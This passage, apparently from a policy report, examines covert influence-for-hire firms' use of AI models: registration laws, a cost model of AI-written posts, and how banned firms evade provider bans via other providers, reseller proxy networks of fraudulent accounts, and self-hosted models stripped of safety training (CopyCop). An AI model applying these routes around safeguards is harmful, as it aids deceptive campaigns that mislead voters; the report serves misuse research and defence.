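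France had a register before its municipal elections of March 2026. A law of July 25, 2024 requires people who do influence work for certain foreign clients to declare it to the authority that oversees lobbying. The joint committee's text, in Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à prévenir les ingérences étrangères en France*, applies this duty to communications aimed at the public as well as meetings with officials. But the client must be a non-EU government or political party, or a body that such a government controls or mostly funds, and the work must aim to influence French public decisions or policy. The duty probably would not have covered LKM's articles about Congo, even though LKM is French.

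Viginum, the French monitoring agency, found four foreign operations aimed at the municipal elections. Two were Russian campaigns it already knew about, and two were new. Hydras Danbau, one of the new operations, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites. The other, Rokh Solis, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise, and Viginum thought it resembled BlackCore's work. Viginum judged that none of the four had much visibility.

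The operations prompted demands for a new law. In the Assemblée nationale, François Piquemal, a deputy from La France Insoumise, asked the government whether it would finally introduce a bill. The government's planning body, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, had called in April for a new "democratic shield". In June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu warned of "mercenariat numérique", or digital mercenaries. Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, avoided that term but told Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that there is a real economy of disinformation, with more and more private companies selling influence. She added that Viginum has no power to order a platform to remove anything.

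The bill that followed does not regulate those companies. Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), which the government introduced on July 22 under an accelerated procedure, has three articles:

- Judges could order hosts and platforms to stop the spread of false or misleading claims that seriously threaten national interests, even outside election periods.
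- The fast court procedure that France created in 2018 for national elections would cover all elections. It had not applied to the municipal elections that Viginum was watching.
- The maximum prison sentence for using false news to divert votes or increase abstention would rise from one year to three, or to six if the offender acted for a foreign power, company or organisation.

As far as is known, the bill had not become law by early December 2026. The first two articles would help a candidate get a fake website taken down, but they apply only to the content and its host, so the firm that made the site could sell the same service again. They also require the claims to be manifestly inaccurate or misleading, so they would not cover a network of fake personas that posted only true stories. Under the third article, a firm's staff could go to prison, but a prosecutor would have to show an effect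 on voters, which researchers can rarely do for a covert campaign.

### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's political advertising regulation covers messages spread "by any means", normally for payment, on behalf of a political actor or to influence a vote or a law. Each advert needs a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor and the amount paid. Firms that provide advertising services must ask who the sponsor is and keep records. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political adverts about an election or referendum in the three months before it.

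A paid comment from a fake account can meet this definition, so an agency that posts masses of comments about a French election for a client would break the rules if it didn't name the client. A campaign aimed at readers in Africa or Asia would usually fall outside the regulation, wherever the agency was based.

So far the regulation has mostly changed the behaviour of large, visible companies. Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU around the time it took effect, complaining that the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. Lawful parties therefore lost a channel where the public could inspect their spending. Archimedes Group, which advertised on Facebook, would have lost it too. But most of the firms that OpenAI and Anthropic caught relied on fake accounts and websites, which don't require adverts. Campaigns that can no longer advertise openly may even find such services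 more attractive.

### Controls on exports and hacking tools

Israel comes closest to licensing some of the companies in this trade. Under its 2007 defence export law, a company needs a defence ministry licence to market controlled defence products abroad, and then another to export them. These controls cover spyware such as NSO Group's Pegasus. Such licensing can let a government shrink a market quickly. After the Pegasus scandal, Israel reportedly cut the list of countries eligible to buy its cyber products from 102 to 37 in November 2021.

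The Israeli controls were written for weapons and surveillance, and they do not appear to cover ordinary software for running fake accounts. The main international list they draw on includes hacking software and some network surveillance systems, but not software for managing avatars. A sale to a foreign army might count as a defence service. Team Jorge's hacking would be easier to bring under the law than its 30,000 avatars.

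The Pall Mall Process has the same limit. Britain and France launched it in February 2024 to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools, and in April 2025 more than 20 governments backed a code of practice for how states regulate, buy and use them. The code is voluntary and does not cover covert influence services unless they involve hacking. It is still a useful model because it asks governments to behave responsibly as customers as well as regulators. A similar code for influence services could commit governments not to hire firms that run fake accounts. Governments could agree on it more quickly than on a treaty, but it would be no easier to enforce.

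| Law or agreement | Does it cover covert influence services? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US FARA | Yes, for foreign clients, if the agent works in the United States | Firms working from abroad; domestic clients |
| UK registration scheme | Yes, if a foreign power directs political activity in Britain | Private clients; opposition parties |
| French register | Yes, for states and parties outside the EU that target French policy | Most private clients; campaigns aimed at other countries |
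| EU advertising regulation | Yes, for paid political messages aimed at the EU | Campaigns aimed elsewhere |
| Israeli export controls | Apparently only in special cases, such as hacking | Ordinary fake-account services |
| Pall Mall Process | No, except for any hacking involved | Fake accounts, fake news sites and the rest of the trade |

Even if every government enforced these rules perfectly, they would not cover the Comm&Sense campaign if, as seems likely, a Philippine client paid a Philippine firm to influence Philippine readers. Nor would they cover the Kenyan tweets if the customer and whoever paid for the tweets were Kenyan. Only a licence that applied regardless of the client's nationality would cover such work.

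### Firms that would never apply

Supporters of registration accept the objection that only honest consultancies will register, but argue that failing to register is much easier to prove than deception. A prosecutor who had a firm's invoices would not need to work out how its comments affected public opinion. The law could also punish clients for hiring an unregistered firm, since a political party with auditors and a reputation has more to lose than a contractor who works under an alias.

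This reply is convincing for companies such as LKM and Comm&Sense, which had an ordinary business that a conviction could damage, but much less so for Team Jorge. It also assumes that someone enforces the law. The United States has had a broad registration law for decades but has done little to enforce it.

Registration can hurt an organization even when prosecutors aren't enforcing the law. A 2018 legal memo, leaked to The Guardian and cited by the Quincy Institute, warned that complying with FARA would damage the reputation of American groups that received Israeli funding and direction, and discussed ways to avoid registering. The memo supports arguments both for and against registration, since it suggests that publicity is a deterrent but that the people it deters look for ways to avoid it.

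### Defining the deception

Any licence needs a definition of the licensed activity, and "influence" is too broad because it takes in every advertising agency, charity and newspaper. A narrower rule could cover anyone paid to run accounts or outlets that are falsely presented as independent of the client. It would cover LKM's invented journalists and the Kenyan marketer's "ordinary Kenyans", but not a speechwriter, whose client delivers the speech under their own name.

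Some cases would still be hard to classify. A paid influencer may believe every word of a sponsored post, and a human rights group may hide a foreign donor to protect its staff. The reporters who exposed Team Jorge used false identities themselves, though to gather information rather than to sway the public. A rule could exempt research and journalism, but influence firms would then call themselves researchers, just as the sellers of the Malaysian platform called their product a tool against disinformation.

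Governments could also use a register against their critics. Russia has used its "foreign agent" law against charities and independent media since 2012, and Georgia's government described its own 2025 law as a copy of FARA. In September 2025 President Trump told counterterrorism task forces to investigate possible FARA violations by non-governmental organisations and people with foreign ties, as part of a campaign against political violence. The law firm Saul Ewing expects more scrutiny of nonprofits. Charities are easier to find than hidden firms because they publish their addresses and accounts, so a register meant for those firms could end up being enforced mostly against critics of the government.

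### American free-speech law

The US Constitution makes a licence much harder to defend than a register. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's requirement that professional fundraisers get a licence before asking for donations, partly because officials could delay a decision indefinitely. Courts would be at least as suspicious of a licence for political persuasion. The Supreme Court also struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, so a rule against all hidden authorship would probably fail.

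The Supreme Court has been more willing to uphold disclosure rules. It upheld FARA's labelling rules in 1987 and disclosure for election advertising in *Citizens United* in 2010, even as that decision freed companies to spend money on elections. A law that made paid firms name their foreign clients would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. Foreign companies working abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution, but Americans have a right to receive their posts, so Congress could not ban the material outright.

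### When the government is the client

A licensing system gives the government a say over firms it may want to hire. Israel licensed the export of Pegasus, and officials had diplomatic reasons to approve sales that human rights groups opposed. Israel has also bought influence services from Clock Tower X and the marketing firm that invented an American think tank. In Malaysia, the seller of the election-manipulation platform sought a contract with the communications regulator, which might be a natural choice to issue licences.

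Official recognition can also help a dubious firm sell its services. The Guardian reported in 2023 that Tal Hanan's company, Demoman, appeared on a website that Israel's defence ministry ran to promote defence exports. A client might mistake that directory entry for a licence to run avatars.

A public register is less vulnerable to favouritism than a licence because it gives officials less discretion. If the law requires a firm to publish its contract, a friendly minister can't approve the firm in secret, although the minister can still decline to prosecute a firm that doesn't register. An independent authority would help, as would rules in the country a campaign targets. American law made Clock Tower X publish its Israeli contract even though the United States and Israel are close allies.

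### Using a registration to check a customer

AI providers could use registers without waiting for a new law. A firm whose clients are already on a public register doesn't need to give OpenAI or Anthropic a confidential list of them. Clock Tower X, for example, is registered under FARA as number 7649, so anyone can look up its client and contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice index shows new informational materials from the firm every few days in summer 2026. A provider could compare what the firm asks a model to write with what the firm files, and ask about anything missing from the filings.

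The provider would first have to know that the customer needed to register. An agency with only American clients doesn't need a FARA number, and a marketing firm that hasn't disclosed its foreign clients won't have one either. LKM could truthfully have told Anthropic that no register covered its work on Congo. A general licence would remove that excuse, but LKM could still have called itself a web publisher and said it didn't need one.

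As with questions about clients, a provider could ask about registration only when an account produces political material in bulk. The customer could then show a registration, explain why it doesn't need one, or refuse to answer. A valid registration should not exempt the customer from further checks, because a registered firm can still run an undisclosed text-message campaign.

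## How much a model adds to an influence firm's business

Bans, identity checks and questions about registration all burden honest customers, so they are worthwhile only if losing access to a model hurts an influence-for-hire firm. Researchers use "uplift" to mean what someone can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. Sceptics think these firms get little uplift because they have never had much trouble producing text but struggle to get people to read it.

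### The sceptics' case

A covert campaign needs something to post, accounts that the platforms haven't closed, and people who follow those accounts. Text was always the cheapest of the three. Long before ChatGPT, a firm could pay freelancers for comments, copy articles from other websites or post the same slogan a thousand times. A firm needs years to build an audience or a lot of money to rent one. Fazze supplied its own script against the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, but it approached influencers to reach their followers.

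Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale, made this argument on OpenAI's behalf when the company disclosed its first cases in 2024. LAist quotes him as saying that AI helped the operators with volume and translation but not with distribution, their main problem. Without a credible way to put content in front of people, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across".

The people behind the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister ran it without ChatGPT, so they had enough text, but they lacked accounts that lasted. According to the ChatGPT user's own status report, platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube with no more than four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

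Operators also pay for accounts. A Russian campaign aimed at Africa used a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was originally named "Farmtown5". OpenAI took the old name as a sign that the operation had acquired the Page from an unrelated supplier.

If the sceptics are right, controlling access to models achieves little. A firm that loses access to Claude can hire a few writers, accept clumsier text and reach the same followers through the same accounts. Governments and companies would do better to target the accounts, the websites and the money.

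### Seven tweets from one prompt

The Rybar case supports the sceptics. The main user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. In January 2026, the account that posted the most popular tweet had more than 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the least popular had 827. Since the same model had written all the tweets, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference in views better than the use of AI did.

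Follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Views can also vary a lot when the audience stays the same. The most popular video on the Stop News operation's TikTok channel had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The subject, the timing and the platform's recommendations presumably matter too.

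A bigger problem with using the tweets to measure uplift is that ChatGPT wrote every tweet in the batch. The comparison therefore shows how much the accounts mattered, but not how tweets written by a person would have done on those accounts or how many tweets Rybar would have managed without ChatGPT. OpenAI noticed that some of the accounts also posted text its models had not written, which would allow a comparison of the two kinds of post, but it has not published one. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that the model was not decisive, because it sells the model.

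### Cheap Tricks

Graphika reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) compared well-documented campaigns that used AI with what experts had expected. In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had predicted that language models would bring more operators, bigger campaigns and more convincing messages. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that campaigns had become faster and bigger, but their content was still poor and seldom reached real users.

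Some campaigns made basic mistakes. A network that Graphika calls Falsos Amigos, very likely based in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to pass on articles from CGTN, China's state television network. It tried to hide where the articles came from but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the model in the published article. Other campaigns used video presenters whose lips did not match their words.

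Some cases fit this conclusion less well. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China, combined AI voice-overs with stock footage in more than 4,500 videos. The channels received 120 million views and gained 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the videos still failed to win organic engagement, which may be right, since anyone can buy views and subscribers. They also report that CopyCop's posts got minimal engagement, while Viginum judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. These findings could both be true, because many people can see a post without clicking on it.

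Graphika could only review campaigns that someone had caught. Investigators find a website with an AI prompt left in a headline much more easily than one checked by a careful editor, so the sample probably makes AI content look worse than it is. Most of the campaigns were also run for or alongside states, so they are a weak guide to commercial firms.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two operations that reached real audiences. One was "Dark Clark", the Russian campaign behind the fake research centre in Latin America, which OpenAI rated Category Five on the Breakout Scale. The other was "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian campaign, which it rated Category Four.

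Dark Clark is named after "Mia Clark", the invented leader of a centre that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Dark Clark spent its effort on people. Its operators' internal reports discussed wages, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The model contributed little to the material that caused trouble. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. A person could write a script like that in an hour. The water recording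 probably worked because people in a crisis were ready to believe it.

The operators had reason to exaggerate their success in internal reports. The fact-checks and the official denial are better evidence of reach, because other people wrote them.

Bogus Bylines reached readers through real publications. Its operators pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists, and OpenAI found almost 100 articles with those bylines in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also used it to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies.

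That contrast resembles the one between Rybar's tweets. The same operators used the same model for both kinds of text, but only the articles had an established outlet behind them. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI was struck by how closely the two operations resembled complex ones from before AI, with a model making some of the work easier. But the model may have helped the Iranians more than this suggests, because a native Persian speaker writing for an English-speaking editor needs good English, and a model supplies it for a few dollars a month.

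Neither operation is a confirmed case of influence-for-hire. OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia and Iran but did not attribute either operation to a government agency. It saw signs connecting Dark Clark to Politology, the former Wagner influence arm. Johnson reports that OpenAI thought the Iranian activity resembled "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", but it named no firm. The campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, which did use a contractor, reached Category Four much as Bogus Bylines did, through articles on established news sites.

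### What a model did for DC Weekly

The best evidence that a model can change an operation comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence campaign. The site copied its articles until September 2023, then began using a language model to rewrite them, so researchers could compare the two periods. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site posted before it was publicly exposed, and *Generative propaganda* analyzes 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

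They dated the change to September 20. Before then, every article was a nearly word-for-word copy, usually from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, or from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Afterwards the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere the same day. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Notes in other articles revealed the operators' instructions, such as to favour Republicans or sound cynical about NATO. The model had also scored source articles for importance, apparently to help choose which to rewrite.

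The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline. Using the slow months would have made the model's effect look larger.

The subjects changed too. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, which is higher when a single article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though this doesn't directly measure how many topics the site covers. In a second test, another model scored articles from June and October on whether they mentioned particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

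To see whether quality had fallen, Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period made people much more likely to agree with its main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

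The study is limited as evidence of uplift. Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out that something else in the operation, such as its staff, changed at the same time. They also don't know what the articles cost to produce. DC Weekly is an odd example of using a model to save money, because copying an article costs even less than having a model rewrite it. The operators gained a wider choice of sources. They could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian one, and give it the politics they wanted, and a reader who searched for a sentence would not find the original. LKM used Claude for much the same purpose.

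More articles also did not necessarily mean more readers. DC Weekly's best-known success was the false story about President Zelensky's yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The operation carefully made up that story and over a dozen others, and most of the AI articles around them were filler. The yacht story's spread could fairly be credited to the lie itself, but the lie needed a site that looked like a newspaper, which meant publishing fresh articles every day.

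A model also makes such a site easy to replace. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, several similar sites appeared within months, posing as news outlets from other American cities. Current models are far ahead of GPT-3 and should make fewer of the mistakes that gave DC Weekly away.

### What a post costs

The economic argument for uplift goes back to Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser compared paying people to write propaganda with paying them to review what a model has written. He estimated that a model saves money once roughly a quarter of its output is usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. He also found that a provider's monitoring of its customers imposes little extra cost on propagandists who can switch to an open-source model.

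An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a post written by hand costs $2.00. A model generates a draft for $0.01, and an employee spends $0.40 worth of time deciding whether to use it. The firm throws away the drafts it can't use, so it has to spread their cost over the good ones:

cost of a usable post = (cost of generating + cost of reviewing) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

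If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $0.82 ($0.41 ÷ 0.5). The model costs the same per usable post as the human writer when 20.5% of its drafts are usable ($0.41 ÷ $2.00).

| How the firm gets a post | Cost of a usable post |
|---|---|
| An employee writes it | $2.00 |
| Model, 20% of drafts usable | $2.05 |
| Model, 50% usable | $0.82 |
| Model, 90% usable | $0.46 |
| Model, 50% usable, with a $200 ban every 1,000 posts | $1.02 |

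Nearly all of the money pays for the reviewer. A free model would reduce the $0.82 cost only to $0.80, so the subscription price hardly affects the decision. The quality of the drafts matters much more. A firm can also save money by skipping review, but it then risks publishing an article with text that identifies GPT-3 as its author.

The saving also depends on the length of the text. Comm&Sense wanted comments of about ten words, which take little longer to write than to check. If writing a comment cost $0.20, checking one cost $0.10, and half of a model's drafts were usable, each usable comment would cost $0.22, slightly more than one written by a person. The model would save money only if more than 55% of its drafts were usable, which is probably achievable with a current model. The clearest savings are on long articles and on text in languages that the firm's staff can't write.

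Suppose the provider bans the firm after every 1,000 posts, and each ban costs the firm $200 in new accounts, lost time and software repairs. That adds $0.20 to each post, bringing the cost with the model to $1.02. This is still about half the price of a human writer, so the firm wouldn't go back to writing by hand. It would leave this provider only if another source of text added less than $0.20 to the cost of each post. Otherwise, its cheapest option is to open a new account after each ban.

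Bans would have to add $1.18 to the cost of each post to make human writers cheaper. The provider could catch the firm sooner, about every 170 posts, or make each ban more expensive, which identity checks can help with. If a firm needed new documents and a new company registration each time, bringing the cost of a ban to $1,000, bans would add $1 to each post. A ban just before an election would cost even more, because the firm might lose its whole fee.

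### Small clients

The sceptics' case is most convincing for large campaigns. At the prices in the example, a model would save $118,000 on 100,000 posts. That is about 2% of the €6 million that Tal Hanan said was his minimum fee for a presidential campaign, so he would probably not have turned down the job for lack of a better text generator.

At the bottom of the market, the model can bring a firm clients it could not have served before. A candidate for a town council, for example, might want 1,000 comments and have $1,500 to spend. Writing them by hand would cost the firm $2,000, so it could not take the job. With the model they would cost $820, leaving $680 for the firm's accounts and profit. The town would then get a covert campaign it would not otherwise have had. The Kenyan marketer, who also wrote for shops, seems to have worked at about this level.

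Despite their doubts about quality, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write that AI has enabled "cheap, fast, and outsourced" supply chains for influence operations. They mention that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue linked Doppelgänger to Argon Labs, a small Moscow marketing company. A subcontractor like this can take on more work if it doesn't have to hire for each new language.

A model can also help run the accounts, which weakens the sceptics' distinction between text and distribution. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese team that campaigned against American data centers asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The 2025 persona service used Claude to decide which posts each persona should like or answer. An employee who no longer has to log in to each account and keep up its conversations can run more accounts. But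 this help does not produce an account with 600,000 followers, and LKM's 250 new accounts on X did not attract much of an audience.

No one has shown that cheap AI-generated text has brought many new firms or clients into the trade. A good test would be to repeat the Oxford Internet Institute's 2020 count of firms, which predates ChatGPT, using the same method.

If all the firms in a market use a model, competition should push their prices down, and most of the saving will go to the clients. A firm that loses access then has to compete with costs of $2.00 a post against rivals who pay $0.82. A ban could therefore seriously damage one firm even if the total amount of covert influence stayed about the same.

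### Margins, beliefs and votes

Nobody outside the firms knows how much money they save by using a model. The public has seen asking prices, sales pitches and a few posting quotas, but no accounts that show what a firm spent on writers before and after it adopted a model. It is also unknown what share of a model's drafts are usable. A provider can see how often a customer asks for another version, but it can't easily tell which drafts the customer threw away.

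The evidence about beliefs comes mostly from surveys. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that articles by GPT-3, an old model, were nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

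But the people in these surveys had agreed to read an article and gave their opinion just afterwards. A voter who scrolls past the same article on Facebook may read only the headline, see the opposite claim an hour later and forget both by election day. Neither Goldstein and colleagues nor Wack and colleagues measured votes. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats the campaigns' effect on public opinion as an open question.

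Simulations can't yet show how much a model adds to an influence firm's business. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network with up to 100,000 simulated users. They ran each campaign twice, once with covert operators and once without, and measured how much further the operators moved the simulated population toward the campaign's goal. Researchers would like to make this comparison in a real election. But in the simulation, a model evaluates each post that a simulated user sees, and a rule chosen in advance determines how far the user's opinion shifts. Olejnik and colleagues say the result does not estimate real-world persuasion.

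## Where a banned firm can go next

A banned influence-for-hire firm still has clients to serve, so it has good reason to look for another model. Criminologists call this displacement, as when police clear drug dealers from one street corner and the dealers set up on another. If banned firms simply move, bans by OpenAI and Anthropic change who supplies the trade without shrinking it. But a ban does some good, even when the firm survives, if moving delays the firm's work, makes it worse or loses the firm clients.

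A surveillance platform for Mali's government kept running on other models after Anthropic banned the accounts behind it. This is the clearest published example of a user switching after a ban, though it does not involve an influence firm. An influence firm could also keep operating by signing up with another provider, buying access through a reseller, or running an open-weight model itself.

### Another provider

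Some operators already use several providers before they are banned, so a ban by one leaves them with the others. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the Bangladeshi operator took the 1,500 image prompts to other companies' models. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT user who wrote articles for the invented academic "Dr. Manuel Godsin" also used Google's Gemini, apparently for pictures. Stop News was using other companies' video tools when it returned to ChatGPT.

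Providers also differ widely in what their models will write, with compliance in InfoOps Bench ranging from 9% to 91%. A firm can find the permissive models by trying the same request on a few chatbots. Zhipu, the Chinese AI developer also known as Z.ai, did something similar while trying to copy the hacking skills of American models. Anthropic says that after its safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempts on Claude Fable, Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards.

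Providers share leads case by case, but there is no known common list of banned customers, so other providers may not learn of a ban unless it is made public. If LKM had applied to another provider the day after its ban, using its real name and registration papers, that provider might have had no reason to refuse. After Anthropic named LKM in September 2026, the provider could have found a reason with a simple web search.

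A firm's options also depend on where it is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, a paper for a European research centre on hybrid threats, Hanhijärvi (2026) finds that influence actors linked to China can use capable domestic tools, while those linked to Russia rely on whatever the open market offers. A Chinese contractor that loses ChatGPT may just go back to a local supplier.

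A banned firm that moved to a Chinese provider could have ended up back on Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic could have seen its prompts. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reports no banned firm among these customers, but it did find others who would not have wanted an American company to see their work. One, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency.

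### Resellers and proxy networks

A banned firm can try to buy access to the same model through someone else. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and a market in unauthorised access has developed around that restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that spread their customers' requests over many fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic and some on cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

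The buyers Anthropic identified were AI labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. By September 2026 Anthropic had linked more Chinese labs to such campaigns, including Alibaba's. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group of Claude accounts.

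Nobody has shown publicly that an influence-for-hire firm bought model access from a reseller like this, and none of Anthropic's nine influence cases describes one doing so. Anthropic does say that influence actors hid their access to Claude with "third-party services that masked their IP address", which could be resellers or ordinary privacy tools. Influence firms may still be among the resellers' customers, because the network with 20,000 accounts mixed the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers, whom Anthropic does not identify.

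A firm like the 2025 persona service could probably regain access to a model through resellers after a ban. The closest known case is a dating fraud whose operators, Anthropic found, obtained and rotated their access to Claude through Chinese resellers. They ran more than 20 versions of a dating app, where American users paid to keep chatting. Claude wrote the messages for the fake people, who outnumbered the real ones by about three to one, and Anthropic counted about 2.36 million of these messages in two weeks. Like the fraud, the persona service needed a model to keep many invented people in character.

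A banned firm would also be harder to notice than the labs were. Anthropic found the labs partly because they sent huge numbers of similar prompts through coordinated accounts. If each of LKM's 8,913 articles took one request, the three labs' exchanges outnumbered LKM's requests by about 1,800 to one. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of proxy accounts to the organisation behind them, and it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale. These measures may cut off a reseller's small customers along with its large ones, but Anthropic may never learn the small customers' names.

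Resellers are risky for an influence firm whose clients expect secrecy. One criminal group advertised discounted access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the Anthropic login details of anyone who signed up. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such conversations as training data, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect them. An influence firm that pasted a client's brief into such a service could not know who would read it.

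### CopyCop's own models

CopyCop, a Russian network that sometimes left its prompts in published articles, is the best-documented influence operation to run its own models. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates CopyCop's websites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The network set up at least 300 sites between January and September 2025.

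Several pieces of evidence point to self-hosted models:

- In February 2025 a fake American news site published an article containing a chatbot's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023. That date is close to the cutoff for a model in Meta's Llama 3 family.
- In March a website tied to Dougan displayed a login page for software that people use to chat with models on their own servers.
- Dougan told French television that he ran his own models, and the broadcast showed some of his code for doing so.
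- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU helped pay for his servers.

Recorded Future considers it "very likely" that CopyCop hosts its own models, with their safety training removed. It is less sure which models these are, but suggests two modified versions of Llama 3, partly because they were the most popular ones available and partly because of the knowledge cutoff date, which models often get wrong when asked. The evidence is much stronger for self-hosting than for either version.

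At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said he wanted such models because Western ones were biased and none were very good at amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain them with. CopyCop shows that an operation can manage without commercial providers, but since a ban was not Dougan's stated reason, it does not show that a ban will make an operation leave them.

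Running its own models seems to have lowered the quality of CopyCop's output. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this "likely" made it harder for the network to avoid mistakes. On some pages, the published text was the model's reply that the source article was unclear and that it needed more information to produce the requested JSON. LKM's automated publishing relied on usable JSON for every article. But the two suspected models are very small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and a simple check before publication would have caught the worst errors.

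CopyCop reached people despite the mistakes. Recorded Future says its stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale. The ones that spread were mostly deepfakes, fake whistleblower interviews and invented documents, which pro-Russian influencers then promoted. The language model mainly rewrote ordinary news to make the sites look real, and a weak model was good enough for that. Of 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, 29 had published only rewritten news.

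CopyCop's funding differs from a commercial firm's, because military intelligence reportedly helped pay its costs. An agency would have to pay for its own equipment and find someone to maintain it, though a good desktop computer is enough to run a model this small.

### Small models as political personas

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether models that run on consumer hardware could keep up political personas in an argument. He used three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, along with Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. He gave each model eight personas, from far left to far right, each with its own tone and style. For example, one far-right persona was aggressive and sarcastic, and a moderate one was empathetic and motivational.

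The personas replied to 180 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In one condition the model answered the original post, and in the other it argued against the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. A locally run model scored each of the 11,520 replies from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and politics fitted the persona.

The median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3, and no model refused a request. The choice of model explained about 5% or less of the variation in how well the replies matched the persona and its politics, while the design of the persona mattered much more. Arguing raised the share of the extreme personas' replies that counted as strongly ideological from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

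Olejnik got these results without specially modified models, though harsher requests may require them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 collections of open-weight models with altered safeguards, found that unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, including ones for election disinformation, and that modified models complied far more often.

Olejnik's small models often missed the requested length. He asked for about 300 characters, but when the models answered an original post, at most a quarter of any model's replies came within 20% of that. LKM set exact character limits, so with these models it would have needed an extra step to trim or reject articles. The 2025 persona service mostly needed moderate views, and Olejnik's moderate personas scored lower than the far-left and far-right ones for sticking to their politics, though partly because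 the scoring rewards strong language.

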